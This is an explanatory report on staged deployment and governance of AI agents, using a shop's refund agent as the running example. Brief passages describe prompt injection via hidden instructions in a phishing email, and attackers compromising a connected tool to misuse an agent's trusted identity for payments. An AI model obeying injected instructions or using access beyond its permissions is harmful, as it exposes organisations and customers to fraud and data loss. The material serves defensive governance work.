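# Staged deployment of autonomous AI agents and the governance it requires first

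## What it means to deploy AI agents in stages

An AI agent is a system that uses a model to plan and take actions towards a goal. The model is usually a large language model (LLM), software that produces text in response to text. The agent acts through tools, which are connections to other software, such as an email account, a customer database or a payment system. An organisation deploying an agent has to decide how much it may do without a person's approval. Staged deployment means expanding the agent's tasks, access or freedom to act one stage at a time, with each expansion conditional on evidence from the previous stage. Rapid deployment means letting the agent act across its whole intended scope from the start, without a person approving each action.

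Ordinary businesses now face this choice. On 30 November 2026, Amazon Web Services added three capabilities to its AI products for customer service departments, including agents that handle refunds, according to PYMNTS's *AWS Launches AI Agents That Predict Returns and Process Refunds* (2026). A refund is a convenient example because it is small and familiar, and it moves money.

### One refund, five arrangements

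Suppose a customer tells a shop that a $60 kettle arrived broken. In the simplest arrangement, a model reads the message and drafts a reply. An employee corrects the draft, sends it, and issues the refund in the payment system. In a slightly more ambitious arrangement, the shop also gives the model the order record and the refund rules, and the model recommends refunding $60 because the item was damaged and the customer made the claim within 30 days. The employee still decides whether to give the refund and makes the payment.

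Both are generative AI automation, which means using a model to produce text, code or analysis inside a fixed process where a person or ordinary software takes any resulting action. It matters more that the process is fixed than that a person is involved. A shop could connect the recommendation to a script that pays whenever the model's answer is "eligible", and this would still be generative AI automation, even with no employee checking the payment. The model can only return an answer at one point in a process that somebody else designed. It cannot decide to open another order or write to the courier. In the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, six cyber security agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom similarly distinguish generative AI, which makes content for people to use or act on, from agentic AI,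 which connects to other software and takes actions itself.

In the third arrangement, the shop has an agent that looks up the order, asks the customer for a photograph, checks the delivery record, decides on an amount and prepares the payment. It pays only after an employee approves. In the fourth, the agent can refund up to $100 without asking, while employees watch the totals and read a sample of cases. Larger claims go to a person. In the fifth, the agent handles refunds under a written policy on who qualifies, for how much, and which claims look like fraud. Employees revise the policy, read reports and can switch the agent off.

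Researchers have tested versions of the spending limit. *Progressive Skill Discovery as Access Control for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) includes a test conversation in which a support agent authorized to refund up to $500 dealt with a customer who had paid $899 for a plan with a broken feature. The agent verified the account, opened a ticket for a billing administrator and told the customer why. *Intent-Driven Computing* (2026) describes a simulated refund agent that proposed 847 actions while working through 200 requests. The software around it allowed 423, denied 312 and passed 112 to a person. The denials covered refunds over the limit and attempts to open customer records that the agent had no authority to see. A replay of the same actions showed that raising the limit from $500 to $1,000 would have allowed 89 of the 312 denied actions. A replay cannot show whether those 89 refunds were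 deserved.

The simulated agent had the same capability in both runs, meaning what it is technically able to do. Only its permitted autonomy changed, meaning what an organisation allows an agent to do without asking. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) builds a full governance framework on this distinction. The kettle agent that waits for approval and the one that issues refunds under a policy could likewise be the same software with the same connection to the payment system.

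Product labels are a poor guide to any of this. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) points out that "agent" has no standard definition and that even the leading companies stress different properties. OpenAI describes agents as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", which emphasizes working alone. Anthropic describes them as systems in which LLMs direct their own processes and use of tools, which emphasizes who chooses the steps. A shop that buys a "refund agent" may therefore be buying anything from a recommender to a system that pays out by itself, so it has to ask what the product does.

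### What makes the sequence staged

The five arrangements become a staged deployment when the shop moves between them on evidence. At each decision point, called a gate, the shop uses criteria set in advance to decide whether to move the agent to a higher stage, hold it where it is or move it back. For example, the shop might let the agent pay small claims alone only after employees have overturned fewer than one in 200 of its proposed refunds over two months. A shop that relaxes its controls whenever the approval queue gets long is also moving in steps, but without gates.

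A staged deployment doesn't have to begin with drafting or end with the policy-run agent. A shop may decide to stay at the $100 limit, for example. Rapid deployment can also include controls. A shop that starts with the policy-run agent on the first day can still log every payment and keep an off switch, but it skips the period in which the agent works within narrower limits and shows it can handle wider ones.

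*A Three-Pillar Governance Framework for Safe and Trustworthy AI Agents* (Cheng, Cheng and Siu, 2026) sets out a comparable path in four stages, from agents that only advise, through joint work and then constrained tasks under human review, to agents that act within auditable policy limits. It recommends that demonstrated reliability drive each move, "rather than assumptions of readiness", and contrasts this path with immediate end-to-end automation. Guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate and other cyber agencies likewise recommends phased deployment with increasing access and autonomy, and adds that operators should roll both back after failures. Both sources recommend staging but do not measure its effects. Cheng and colleagues illustrate their path with a customer service email agent, which is only an example and not a live deployment.

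### Five roles for the user

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, describe an agent's autonomy by the role left to its user. They treat autonomy as a design decision and illustrate this by changing only the user's role while keeping the model, tools and computer the same. Their running example is a request for help understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since 2022.

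At the lowest level, the user is an operator. The user plans the research and does most of it, while the agent suggests search terms, summarises a report or completes a line of code. The agent acts only when the user invokes it or approves the action. When the user is a collaborator, the two share the planning and the work. For example, the agent reads reports while the user analyses data, and the user can edit the agent's work or take it over at any moment. When the user is a consultant, the agent makes the plan and carries out most of it, stopping to ask for the user's expertise and preferences. The user can comment, pause the agent and request changes, but may be unable to take over the work.

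The agent contacts an approver only when it is stuck, needs something like a password, or reaches a consequential action. The user can specify beforehand which actions need approval. In the research example, the agent may ask a consultant what they want from the final report, whereas with an approver it picks a format and asks the approver to confirm it. An observer, at the top of the scale, can only read activity logs and press an emergency off switch. Feng and colleagues think the risks of agents at this level may outweigh the benefits in most cases. They allow for exceptions when the agent works in a closed environment or a developer can show that human intervention makes the result worse.

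Feng and colleagues define the user as whoever makes the initial request. For a refund in a shop, that is often the customer, but the employee's role is the one that matters for oversight. If the scale's roles describe the employee instead, the five arrangements are as follows.

| Arrangement | Who decides on the refund | Who makes the payment | Closest role for the employee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model drafts a reply | Employee | Employee | Operator |
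| Model recommends a refund | Employee | Employee | Operator |
| Agent refunds after approval | Agent proposes, employee confirms | Agent | Approver |
| Agent refunds under a limit | Agent up to $100, employee above | Agent | Approver |
| Agent runs refunds under a policy | Agent | Agent | Approver if doubtful claims reach staff, otherwise observer |

None of the stages falls at the collaborator or consultant level, though a shop could use either. An employee and an agent might split a complicated complaint between them, or the agent might ask what would satisfy a long-standing customer. It is more awkward that several stages in a row fall at the approver level. An agent that asks before every payment and one that asks only above $100 are both at this level, because both seek approval under conditions that somebody set in advance, but they pose very different risks to the shop's money.

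Scales of this kind are much older than language models. Sheridan and Verplank's *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978), a study of remotely controlled underwater vehicles, lists ten levels of automation, from a human doing the work to a computer deciding and acting alone. The list became a model for later ones. The best-known scale, the engineering society SAE's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021, first issued in 2014), sorts driving automation into six levels, from 0 (none) to 5 (full).

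Two details of the driving scale also apply to agents. First, a level applies to the feature in use, not the car, so one car can run at different levels on a single trip. Second, the design determines a person's role, even if they neglect it. By SAE's definition, a driver who stops watching the road with adaptive cruise control on is still the driver. Similarly, an employee who clicks "approve" on 300 refunds without reading them is still an approver. A level therefore shows how an organisation intends to divide the work, but doesn't ensure that anyone is doing their share.

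### Why one number can mislead

A shop can expand what its agent does in several ways, and can make each change without the others. It can add tasks, such as exchanges and account closures, or give the agent access to a customer's full history instead of a single order. It can also let the agent serve a twentieth of customers and then all of them, raise its spending limit, or remove the approval step. *Intent-Driven Computing* shows how separate these changes are in a simulation where doubling the agent's spending limit allowed 89 previously denied actions but left 223 blocked. No spending limit would have allowed the agent to open a record it had no right to see.

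*Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (Safin and Balta, 2026) uses the five user roles as an autonomy axis and adds a second five-level axis for what the agent can reach. The second axis runs from reasoning over supplied text, through safe local tools and read-only access to outside sources, to changes that are easy to undo and finally to changes that are hard to undo, such as payments. An agent that scans refund claims for fraud all night and posts its findings to a dashboard is at the top of the autonomy axis, but it cannot make payments. An agent that pays refunds only when an employee triggers each step is at the bottom of the autonomy axis and the top of the second. Ranking the two by autonomy alone would make the fraud scanner look more advanced and more dangerous, even though it can do less harm.

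They also treat reversibility as a property of the action, regardless of who authorises it. An employee's approval may prevent a mistaken refund, but it doesn't make the refund any easier to recover once it has been issued.

Feng and colleagues treat reach and autonomy as separate controls. Safin and Balta agree that the two can vary independently, but argue that an agent with more autonomy should have less reach, because people have fewer chances to correct it. The argument is plausible, although they offer their curve of workable combinations only as a sketch, with no formal relationship behind it. A shop therefore cannot use the curve to calculate how far to cut an agent's spending limit when it removes an approval step.

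Another option is to grade classes of action instead of the whole agent. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) recommends this because one agent does both trivial and consequential things. Its classes include read-only inspection, local edits that someone can reverse, messages to outsiders and financial transactions. For each class, it recommends stating what permission the agent needs, when it must stop and how to recover if something goes wrong. Permissions should name people as well as systems, since access to a shared calendar does not include the authority to cancel someone else's meeting. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) keeps six levels but defines each by the rights a system exercises without a human involved at the moment of action. Every level includes data access, with tools added at the third level, actions at the fourth and delegation to other agents at the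 fifth. These levels also apply to a class of task rather than a whole system. The list of actions is more useful for someone running a deployment because an engineer can turn it into settings, though levels still help when explaining the plan to a board.

The lines also multiply one another's effects. Suppose the shop's agent can refund up to $100 without approval and handles 300 claims a day. If it starts paying claims it should refuse and the shop takes two days to notice, it could pay out up to $60,000 without exceeding the limit on any single refund. Opening the agent to twice as many customers would double that figure, even if the spending limit and autonomy level stayed the same.

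### The deployer's stages and the developer's

Developers and deployers stage different things. The developer is the company that makes the model or the agent, and it may release a product in stages, for instance to a few testers before the general public. The deployer is the organisation that puts the agent to work, here the shop, and it stages what the agent may do inside its own business, with its own customers and money. The Australian Signals Directorate guidance reflects this split by addressing secure design mainly to developers, and progressive deployment to vendors and operators.

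Even after a developer fully releases an agent, the deployer still has to decide how much autonomy to give it. The developer may have tested the agent on thousands of tasks, but not on this shop's refund rules or against its fraudsters. The deployer's options also depend on what the developer has built, since a shop cannot hold an agent at the approval stage if the product has no way to pause before a payment. Changes the developer makes can also invalidate the evidence for a stage. Feng and colleagues propose that an outside body issue certificates that would cap the autonomy of an agent with a given model, set of tools and environment. A change to any of these could invalidate the certificate, and the developer would have to renew it. Similarly, if a shop's supplier replaces the model in March, the good refund record from January and February is evidence about a different agent.

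### What must exist first, and what waiting costs

Before a shop lets an AI agent issue refunds, it needs a spending limit that the payment system enforces, someone who sees the refund totals in time and can stop the agent, and someone who answers for refunds that go wrong. Australian Signals Directorate guidance describes a scenario involving an agent that sorts support tickets and has no refund duties. An attacker compromises a scheduling component that the organisation added without a proper review, gains access to account functions through the agent, and then moves to neighbouring agents that handle billing and refunds. A shop that planned its stages only around the size of refunds would miss this risk.

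The shop must also decide whether going slowly is worthwhile. Every claim that waits for an employee adds to wages and keeps the customer waiting, and a shop that continues reviews long after they have stopped changing decisions is paying for very little. The six cyber agencies firmly favour caution. They advise organisations to use agentic AI only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, and to consider whether simplifying or dropping a process would serve better than automating it. Their advice concerns security, but the shop also has to consider late refunds and how many mistakes its employees still catch.

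## Whether to automate with generative AI before using agents

A shop that deploys AI in stages could start with a model that only drafts replies and recommends refunds for a few months, or with an agent whose every payment an employee must approve. Generative AI automation looks clearly safer than an agent that pays customers by itself. The difference is smaller when the agent waits for approval, because in both cases no money moves until an employee agrees.

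### The case for starting with drafts

The main argument for first using generative AI only to draft is that its mistakes have no effect until someone acts on them. If a model wrongly recommends refunding a $60 kettle, the shop loses nothing unless an employee approves the refund. The protection comes from the employee, so the shop no longer has it if a script pays refunds on the model's recommendation.

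An agent that waits for approval protects the payment equally well, but before it asks, it opens customer records, searches for information and may write to the courier. The Australian Signals Directorate guidance gives an example of prompt injection, in which hidden instructions in a phishing email lead an email-monitoring agent to download malware. A model without tools could read the same email and write a bad draft, but it could not download anything. Compared with an agent that needs approval, using a model only to write drafts therefore mainly removes the risks that arise before approval.

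An organisation also learns from drafting where the model fails. The research firm Forrester points out in an article on bounded autonomy that a system can do one task brilliantly and fail at a neighbouring one, so benchmark results do not guarantee how well it will perform in a particular business. A model might handle broken kettles well but misread messages from customers who only want a new lid. If employees record why they changed each draft, the shop will have a list of such weaknesses within weeks. The list will be incomplete because each draft tests a single judgement, while an agent can also make mistakes in combining steps, for example by opening the wrong customer's record and then reasoning correctly from it.

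Employees who check a model's drafts can also find faults in data and procedures. Forrester warns of companies where one agent uses the company's definition of "customer", another uses a supplier's and a third uses a department's. In the shop, the warehouse might count the 30-day refund period from dispatch while the website counts it from delivery. An employee checking drafts would notice when the model turned down someone who qualified under the website's terms. If an agent were refusing claims without review, the shop might first hear of the problem from angry customers. But the fault stays hidden if the employee corrects the draft without reporting it, so someone needs the job of collecting corrections and fixing their causes.

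The last argument for starting with generative AI is that the organisation builds basic controls while little is at stake. Forrester recommends starting with an inventory of AI systems and a responsible person for each, then adding shared definitions, evaluation and ways to intervene. It calls these "no regrets" investments because they are useful with or without agents. Its example is Lendi, whose mortgage agents rely on shared data and software services that the company had already built. This is an analyst's opinion, supported by one successful case with no comparison. Drafting also tests only some of the controls an agent needs. A shop whose model cannot reach the payment system could draft replies for a year without building a spending limit or an off switch.

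### What the six cyber agencies recommend

The Australian Signals Directorate guidance, issued by six agencies in May 2026, advises organisations to start using agents on clearly defined, low-risk tasks, and doesn't ask them to use generative AI first. It says never to give an agent broad or unrestricted access, and to put reversibility and containment ahead of efficiency until standards and testing methods mature. It recommends going slowly so that operators have time to learn the agent's limits, which they can hardly do by working with something else.

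The agencies' restriction of agents to low-risk, non-sensitive tasks matters more to the shop than any rule about which technology to adopt first. A refund moves money, and an agent needs the customer's name, address and purchase history to decide on it. On a strict reading, the shop should leave refunds to employees with drafting tools and use an agent for something like sorting messages into queues. It could then start using both on the same day, choosing between them according to each task's risk. The agencies wrote for governments and critical infrastructure as well as ordinary industry, so a shop might reasonably read "low-risk" more loosely than a power company would. They don't say how much money a task can involve before it stops being low-risk.

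A drafting stage can do little about some failures, as one of their invented scenarios shows. An organisation gives a procurement agent wide access to its financial systems, email and contracts to reduce friction, and checks the permissions only at the start. An attacker then compromises a minor tool connected to the agent and uses the agent's trusted identity to change contracts and approve payments, so the logs look legitimate. Even a year of excellent drafts beforehand would not have prevented this if the organisation had then granted the agent the same access.

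### The case for starting with an agent

Checking drafts is poor preparation for supervising actions. A draft is finished and can wait for review, but an agent's work unfolds over many steps, some of them out of the supervisor's sight, and the six agencies warn that it can outpace human monitoring. The supervisor has to know what the agent can reach, when to interrupt it and how to repair a half-finished job. BCG (2025) describes agents as both tools and coworkers, which organisations must manage with methods from human resources and from asset management, and editing replies teaches neither. Knowledge of the work does carry over, since someone who has corrected hundreds of refund recommendations can recognise a bad one. To learn the other skills, the shop would do better to practise with an agent in a test copy of its systems.

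A second objection is that much of the value lies in completing whole processes. Suppose an employee spends ten minutes on a claim, with two spent writing the reply and eight spent finding the order, checking the delivery and making the payment. A model that instantly writes perfect replies would save at most 20% of that time, or 10% if the employee spends a minute checking each draft. An agent that also does the lookups can save far more, even if it waits for approval. Drafting would save a larger share of the time in an office that mostly writes long letters, so an organisation should time its own work before accepting the objection.

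Survey evidence on this point is weak. PYMNTS reports that none of the highly automated firms in one survey worried about recouping their spending on AI, while half of the less automated firms doubted that generative AI could deliver meaningful value. But firms with good early results may have gone on to automate more. Adopting agents is also less urgent than the objection implies. Shanmugam Sudalaimuthu, a software architect writing in Communications of the ACM's *AI Agents*, expects agents to become a commodity, in which case early adopters may not keep their advantage for long. A firm that waits would then lose some months of savings but not its place in the market.

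Automating with generative AI first can also entrench a bad process. The tools fit into the existing process, and once the shop has trained its staff and tuned its instructions around answering complaints by email, it has more reason to keep answering them that way. Lewis Silkin's *The emerging agentic enterprise* (2025), a law firm's summary of a report on agents in business, lists this choice between retrofitting a process and reimagining it among the tensions that agents create. Agents don't solve the problem, though, and Forrester's *Automation Builders, Beware! Don’t Repeat The RPA Mistakes With Agentic Automation* warns that an agent is often a "Band-Aid" over badly connected systems. An agent may even preserve a bad process for longer, because it can work around a missing connection that would otherwise have annoyed employees into demanding a repair.

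While a shop holds off on agents, employees may start using their own. Someone tired of copying order numbers between screens could connect a personal agent to a work mailbox without telling anyone, leaving the shop with an agent that has no limits, log or owner. *The Emerging Agentic Enterprise*, the MIT Sloan Management Review and BCG report that Lewis Silkin summarises, drew on a survey of more than 2,000 people and found agents spreading faster than leaders could redesign processes or assign decision rights. By Lewis Silkin's account, 35% of companies already used agents and another 44% planned to. Fast adoption isn't necessarily unofficial, so these figures are only indirect evidence that employees will use agents without approval. The risk is still a good reason to avoid a long ban without offering an alternative. A shop can give staff an approved agent for some harmless chore while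 refunds stay with the drafting tool.

Finally, models may improve faster than a slow programme advances. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, the company's coding agent, between October 2025 and April 2026. In that period, the share of sessions spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19%, and the estimated value of the average session rose by 27%. Users and their projects may also have changed, but an organisation that spent those months measuring errors in drafts could easily have ended up with figures for a model it no longer used.

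The error rates from a drafting stage go out of date, but a file of 500 difficult claims with the right answers lasts much longer, because the shop can run it on each new model and see what has changed. Repairs to data and refund rules last too. PYMNTS Intelligence's *Agentic AI Breaks Out of the Sandbox* (2026), which draws on a survey of 60 chief product officers at large US firms, puts the fast-mover view strongly. It holds that organisational readiness now limits growth more than technology does, and that the winners will be companies that trust models enough "to take their hands off the wheel". If readiness is the constraint, though, a stage spent repairing records and settling who is responsible addresses the right problem, while trust alone would not fix a mismatch in how the warehouse and the website count the 30 days.

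### Whether experience helps people direct agents

A drafting stage is supposed to prepare people as well as systems. Anthropic's coding study partly tests this by comparing how users with different expertise fared with the same kind of agent. A model used each transcript to grade how well the user seemed to know the task, on a five-level scale from novice to expert. Model-based ratings were also used to determine whether the session achieved what the user wanted. A "verified" success also required hard evidence, such as passing software tests. Anthropic compared sessions that matched on kind of work, estimated value, month, subject and the user's broad occupational group.

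| Outcome | Novice | Intermediate to expert |
|---|---|---|
| Verified success | 15% | 28–33% |
| At least partial success | 77% | 91–92% |
| At least partial success after running into trouble | 60% | 80–81% |
| Abandoned after running into trouble | 19% | 5–7% |

Most of the improvement came between novice and intermediate, with a little more between intermediate and expert. Experts also delegated more, with each instruction setting off about 12 agent actions, compared with five for novices.

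This is evidence for the value of experience with the task, which is different from experience with AI. Anthropic's example is an accountant who has never used Python but knows exactly which reconciliation rules a script must enforce. That accountant counts as an expert, while a senior engineer asking a first question about an unfamiliar programming language counts as a beginner. In the shop, an employee who has handled refunds for ten years is already an expert before editing any AI drafts. The study therefore supports putting that employee in charge of the agent, but gives no direct support to making them edit drafts for six months first. New staff might gain more from editing drafts, provided they learn the refund rules and don't just accept what the model suggests.

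A technical background mattered less. In sessions that produced code, people in software occupations reached verified success 34% of the time, compared with 29% for everyone else. A shop probably doesn't need to hire engineers to direct a refund agent, but it still needs someone technical to set the agent's permissions.

These results have some weaknesses. The ratings of expertise and success came from the same transcripts, and one sign of expertise was whether the user corrected the agent or the agent corrected the user, so a session that went badly for other reasons could have made its user look like a novice. Anthropic also couldn't see whether anyone used the code afterwards. People stayed closely involved in these sessions, making about 70% of the decisions on what to do, while the agent made about 80% of the decisions on how to do it. The study excluded non-interactive use, so it can't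 show whether expertise helps someone who supervises an agent by reading a report the next morning.

### What organisations do in practice

The OECD interviewed people at 25 organisations in 11 countries that build, use or regulate agents. It published the full results in *Agentic AI in organisations* (2026), and Rendtorff-Smith and Harayama (2026) summarise them in *Putting agentic AI systems to work*. None of the organisations reported giving agents unrestricted autonomy. They mostly used agents for sufficiently structured tasks where someone could validate the outcome and errors would do limited harm or could be reversed. Many let agents work alone up to a set checkpoint, where a person had to review or approve the work.

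PyTorchKR's *OECD, 25개 조직 인터뷰로 본 에이전틱 AI 도입 현황* (2026), a Korean summary of the paper, describes a customer-support agent that is used as a drafting tool. It analyses the enquiry, searches internal documents and drafts an answer, which an employee edits and sends. It has the capability of an agent, but for anything the customer sees, it is allowed only the autonomy of a drafting tool. An organisation that buys such a product can learn how the agent searches and plans while keeping most of the protection of drafts, but it has to secure the agent's access to internal documents from the first day.

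The interviews show what cautious organisations do, but not whether caution improved their results. The OECD approached 74 organisations, and 25 took part. All 25 were already involved with agents, and nine were Japanese. They included Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Salesforce, which sell agents. The paper reports what interviewees thought and includes no independent measurements. "Unrestricted autonomy" is also an extreme, so an organisation can avoid it without deploying in stages. A shop could skip the drafting stage, let an agent pay refunds up to $100 on the first day, and still truthfully report that it restricts its agents.

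An earlier, larger survey found similar caution. According to Fortune (2025), Harvard Business Review Analytic Services asked 603 business and technology leaders about agents in July 2025. Only 6% fully trusted agents to run core business processes, while 43% trusted them only with limited or routine tasks and 39% kept them to supervised or non-core work. Workato and Amazon Web Services, which both sell automation, sponsored the research, so the low figure is not one the sponsors would have wanted. However, trust in July 2025 is a poor measure of what agents can do now.

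### When fixed rules or no task would be better

A process may need neither AI drafting nor an agent. The six agencies' advice to consider dropping a process applies to both, and Forrester's *Automation Builders, Beware!* recommends identifying the problem before choosing between an agent, a simple bot, a direct connection between systems and a better process. If most of the shop's kettles arrive broken because of thin packaging, thicker packaging would remove more refund work than any model. For the remaining refunds, ordinary software could pay automatically whenever the courier's scan records damage and the order is less than 30 days old. Such a rule gives the same answer each time, costs almost nothing to run and can't be swayed by a fraudster's message.

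Fixed rules handle unforeseen cases poorly. For example, a customer may write that the kettle "works but smells of burning", which no field in the order record covers. Sudalaimuthu makes the same point about robotic process automation (RPA), in which software bots repeat explicitly programmed steps, leaving no room for ambiguity or exceptions. The shop can combine methods, using rules for plain cases, a model to interpret odd messages, and an agent only for claims that need several lookups in an unpredictable order.

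RPA is also the closest precedent for the argument about sequence, since many companies automated simple work with bots before they had agents. Sudalaimuthu argues that companies with established RPA processes and governance have an edge with agents because they can adapt what they already have. Forrester points to large RPA programmes where bots multiplied, governance was poor and upkeep was expensive, and it worries that agents will repeat this with overlapping functions. Neither offers data. But both accounts can be right if the benefit of early automation comes from the discipline that some companies built around it. A company that has run 400 bots for years without a list of who owns them is badly prepared for agents.

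### Whether some agents should never be built

Some researchers think staged deployment should stop short of full autonomy. In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025), Mitchell, Ghosh and two colleagues at the AI company Hugging Face divide AI systems into five levels by how much control the model has over the program around it. At the first level, the model's output has no effect on what the program does next. At the second, the model chooses between paths; at the third, it chooses tools and their inputs; and at the fourth, it decides which steps to take and when to stop. At the fifth, it writes and runs new code. They define full autonomy as the ability to write and run new code beyond predefined constraints.

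Mitchell and colleagues base their argument on the difference between the fourth and fifth levels. Up to the fourth, developers control what code the agent can reach and can, for example, block it from contacting outsiders. At the fifth, the agent creates its own code and could open a security breach that nobody foresaw or override human control altogether. Mitchell and colleagues also examine 14 values, including accuracy, privacy and safety, and conclude that risks to people grow as users give up control, though some benefits, such as efficiency, can grow too. They reasoned from earlier research and claims about products rather than from a count of accidents.

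For a shop, the paper by Mitchell and colleagues is less restrictive than its title suggests. An agent that handles refunds under a written policy, using a fixed set of tools, is at the fourth level even if no employee approves its payments. Mitchell and colleagues generally prefer systems that keep some human control, but their argument does not require a drafting stage. They would object if the shop gave the agent free use of a computer and let it write its own payment software.

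Adewumi, Alkhaled and colleagues (2025) reach a similar conclusion in *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous*, but they define a fully autonomous system as one that can develop its own objectives and lacks responsible human oversight. An agent that writes new code to issue the refunds it was told to make could be fully autonomous under the earlier definition but not under this one. Adewumi and colleagues also reject a time limit on their position because they think several of their reasons will hold however good the technology becomes.

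Mitchell and colleagues respond to several arguments for full autonomy. Supporters argue that it could help people understand human intelligence and make up for human error and irrationality. Others hope that artificial general intelligence, which some expect to be fully autonomous, could help with problems such as climate change and hunger. Mitchell and colleagues reply that people should always keep some control, even over such a system. Adewumi and colleagues cite Liu and colleagues (2023) as advocates of full autonomy, and object that the proposal builds on current machine learning and inherits its faults.

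The phrase "beyond predefined constraints" causes a more practical difficulty, because coding agents routinely write and run new code. If the closed environment they run in counts as a predefined constraint, the ban would affect few of them. If it doesn't, the ban would cover tools that many people find useful, and the claim by Mitchell and colleagues that full autonomy has no clear benefit becomes hard to defend. Their strongest example is a false alarm in 1980, when computers indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were approaching and people prevented disaster by checking one warning system against another. The example supports human control over irreversible actions, but it is a much weaker argument for human control over something like a $60 refund.

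### When a drafting stage is worth its cost

A rough calculation shows how much a drafting stage must reduce risk to be worthwhile. Suppose that, compared with drafting, an agent would save four minutes of staff time on each of the shop's 300 daily claims. That is 20 hours a day, or $600 at $30 an hour, so 25 working days of drafting cost $15,000 in lost savings. If the failure the shop fears is the two-day run of wrong $100 refunds described earlier, which would cost $60,000, drafting breaks even only if it lowers the chance of that failure by 25 percentage points. That is a large reduction to expect. If the possible loss were $1.5 million, a reduction of one percentage point would be enough.

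The calculation leaves out the value of what the shop learns, and it assumes that the alternative is an agent that makes payments without approval. An agent that waits for approval would prevent many of the same losses and still save time on lookups. Compared with that agent, drafting is worth its cost only if the shop gains enough from handling records and messages more safely and finding faults sooner.

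Starting with generative AI is most likely to prepare an organisation for agents when it doesn't yet know its own process well. A shop whose refund rules are mostly unwritten, or whose systems record conflicting dates, has no standard for judging an agent, and checking AI drafts is an easy way to develop one. Drafting also makes sense when an agent would have access to sensitive records and read messages from strangers, when a wrong action would be expensive or permanent, or when writing takes up most of the working time. In each case, the drafting stage needs an end date, a record of corrections and a person who acts on them, because without these it can run for a year and leave the organisation no better prepared.

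An organisation can skip the drafting stage when the task is low-risk and reversible, it has already tested its access limits and off switch, and people who know the work well will supervise the agent. It can also learn much of what drafting would teach by testing the agent on past cases. A shop with two years of settled claims can run the agent on several thousand of them in a test system, compare its decisions with those of its employees, and investigate the differences. Some of the errors will probably be the employees'. Old claims don't show how customers will respond to the agent, or what fraudsters will try once they know it is there, so even a shop that skips drafting has reason to begin with an agent that asks for approval before each payment.

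## Choosing the first tasks and the level of autonomy

An organisation that has decided to try an agent must choose a task and how much of it the agent may do alone. A sensible order is to describe the task and its possible actions, assess the capability of the whole system, judge the possible harm and whether people could check or undo it, set the permitted autonomy, and record the decision. Haining Zheng and colleagues at ExxonMobil set out a detailed version of this procedure in *Separating Capability from Permission*. They added it to a company process that had used risk questionnaires and trained advisers to review other kinds of AI for two years.

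### Describing the task

"Handling refunds" is too broad a task to assess. It includes reading an order, asking the customer for a photograph, writing to the courier, refusing a claim, paying a claim and perhaps changing the account that receives the money. The list of actions to assess should come from what the agent's tools allow as well as from the job description. If the shop gives the agent an employee's login to the payment system, the agent can do everything that employee can do there, including things nobody intended it to do.

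The World Economic Forum's *AI Agents in Action* (2026), a playbook produced with the consultancy Capgemini, sorts an agent's actions into permitted, conditional and prohibited. The shop might permit the agent to read orders, make payments conditional on approval, and prohibit changes to bank details. For first uses, the playbook recommends tasks where errors do little damage and staff can reverse them. The team should also be able to deploy the agent within weeks on existing systems and judge its work against agreed examples of good work. Sorting customer messages into queues meets these criteria better than paying refunds, since an employee can move a misfiled message and the shop has years of sorted messages to compare with the agent's results. Sorting messages may also save less money, which is why the playbook advises writing down the expected benefit before committing to the cost of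 governing the agent.

Tasks within one department can carry very different risks, so rating a whole department "low risk" is a mistake, though a common one. An agent that suggests headlines and an agent that emails 200,000 customers may both belong to marketing. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), includes a case study of Dayos, a business automation company that introduced an agent for its own IT requests. Dayos set three levels of autonomy by scoring each type of request on how bad an error would be, whether someone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. The agent handles about 60% of requests, such as password resets, without an engineer. For another 30%, such as failed connections between systems, it diagnoses the problem and an engineer approves the fix. It doesn't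 touch the remaining 10%, which include security changes.

### Assessing the whole system

ExxonMobil rates capability and permitted autonomy on separate five-level scales.

| Level | Capability: what the system can do | Permitted autonomy: what the company allows |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Recognise patterns or return simple results when called | Do one bounded task each time a person asks |
| 2 | Reason well enough to advise people | Recommend, while people take every action |
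| 3 | Plan and use tools to complete a task that a person defines | Carry out multi-step work under supervision |
| 4 | Plan and complete open-ended work from a goal | Pursue a goal within fixed limits, with no approval of individual steps |
| 5 | Run, monitor and adapt a whole operation | Make and carry out decisions under policies set beforehand |

A forecasting assistant might have level 2 capability, and an advanced coding agent level 4. A system's autonomy level can't exceed its capability level, but the company may set autonomy lower. For example, the company may limit the coding agent to level 2 autonomy, just as it may require a fully competent employee to ask before acting.

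The rating has to cover the whole system, because agents can do more together than any of them can alone. ExxonMobil's first example is a system that finds and repairs gaps in data from drilling sensors. A supervising agent passes requests to four specialist agents, each with level 3 capability. When asked to "find and fix data gaps", the system locates a gap, searches the logs for its cause and starts a repair job. ExxonMobil rates the combined system at level 4 because it can turn a broad goal into a series of actions, an ability that a reviewer who looked only at the specialists would have missed.

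The same mistake can hide a risk. Suppose one of the shop's agents updates customers' addresses and another sends replacement kettles to the address on file. Each looks fairly harmless, but together they can send a kettle to any address given in a convincing message. The World Economic Forum playbook treats cooperating agents as one system for authorisation, and warns that parts can each comply with policy but violate it together. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (Liu, Saxena and Asthana, 2026) uses a simpler rule, giving a multi-agent system the highest risk tier of any agent in it. One dangerous agent therefore raises the whole system's tier, but the rule could leave the two kettle agents in a middle tier because neither is especially dangerous alone.

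### Judging harm and whether anyone can check the work

IMDA separates factors that make a failure worse from factors that make it more likely. The damage depends on how much error the work can tolerate, whether the agent can access sensitive data and outside systems, how much it can change, and whether people can easily reverse those changes. Failure becomes more likely with greater autonomy, harder tasks, more complex systems, and outside suppliers' products that the organisation can't fully inspect. Access to outside systems affects both severity and likelihood, because an agent can leak data through them and attackers can use them to send it instructions.

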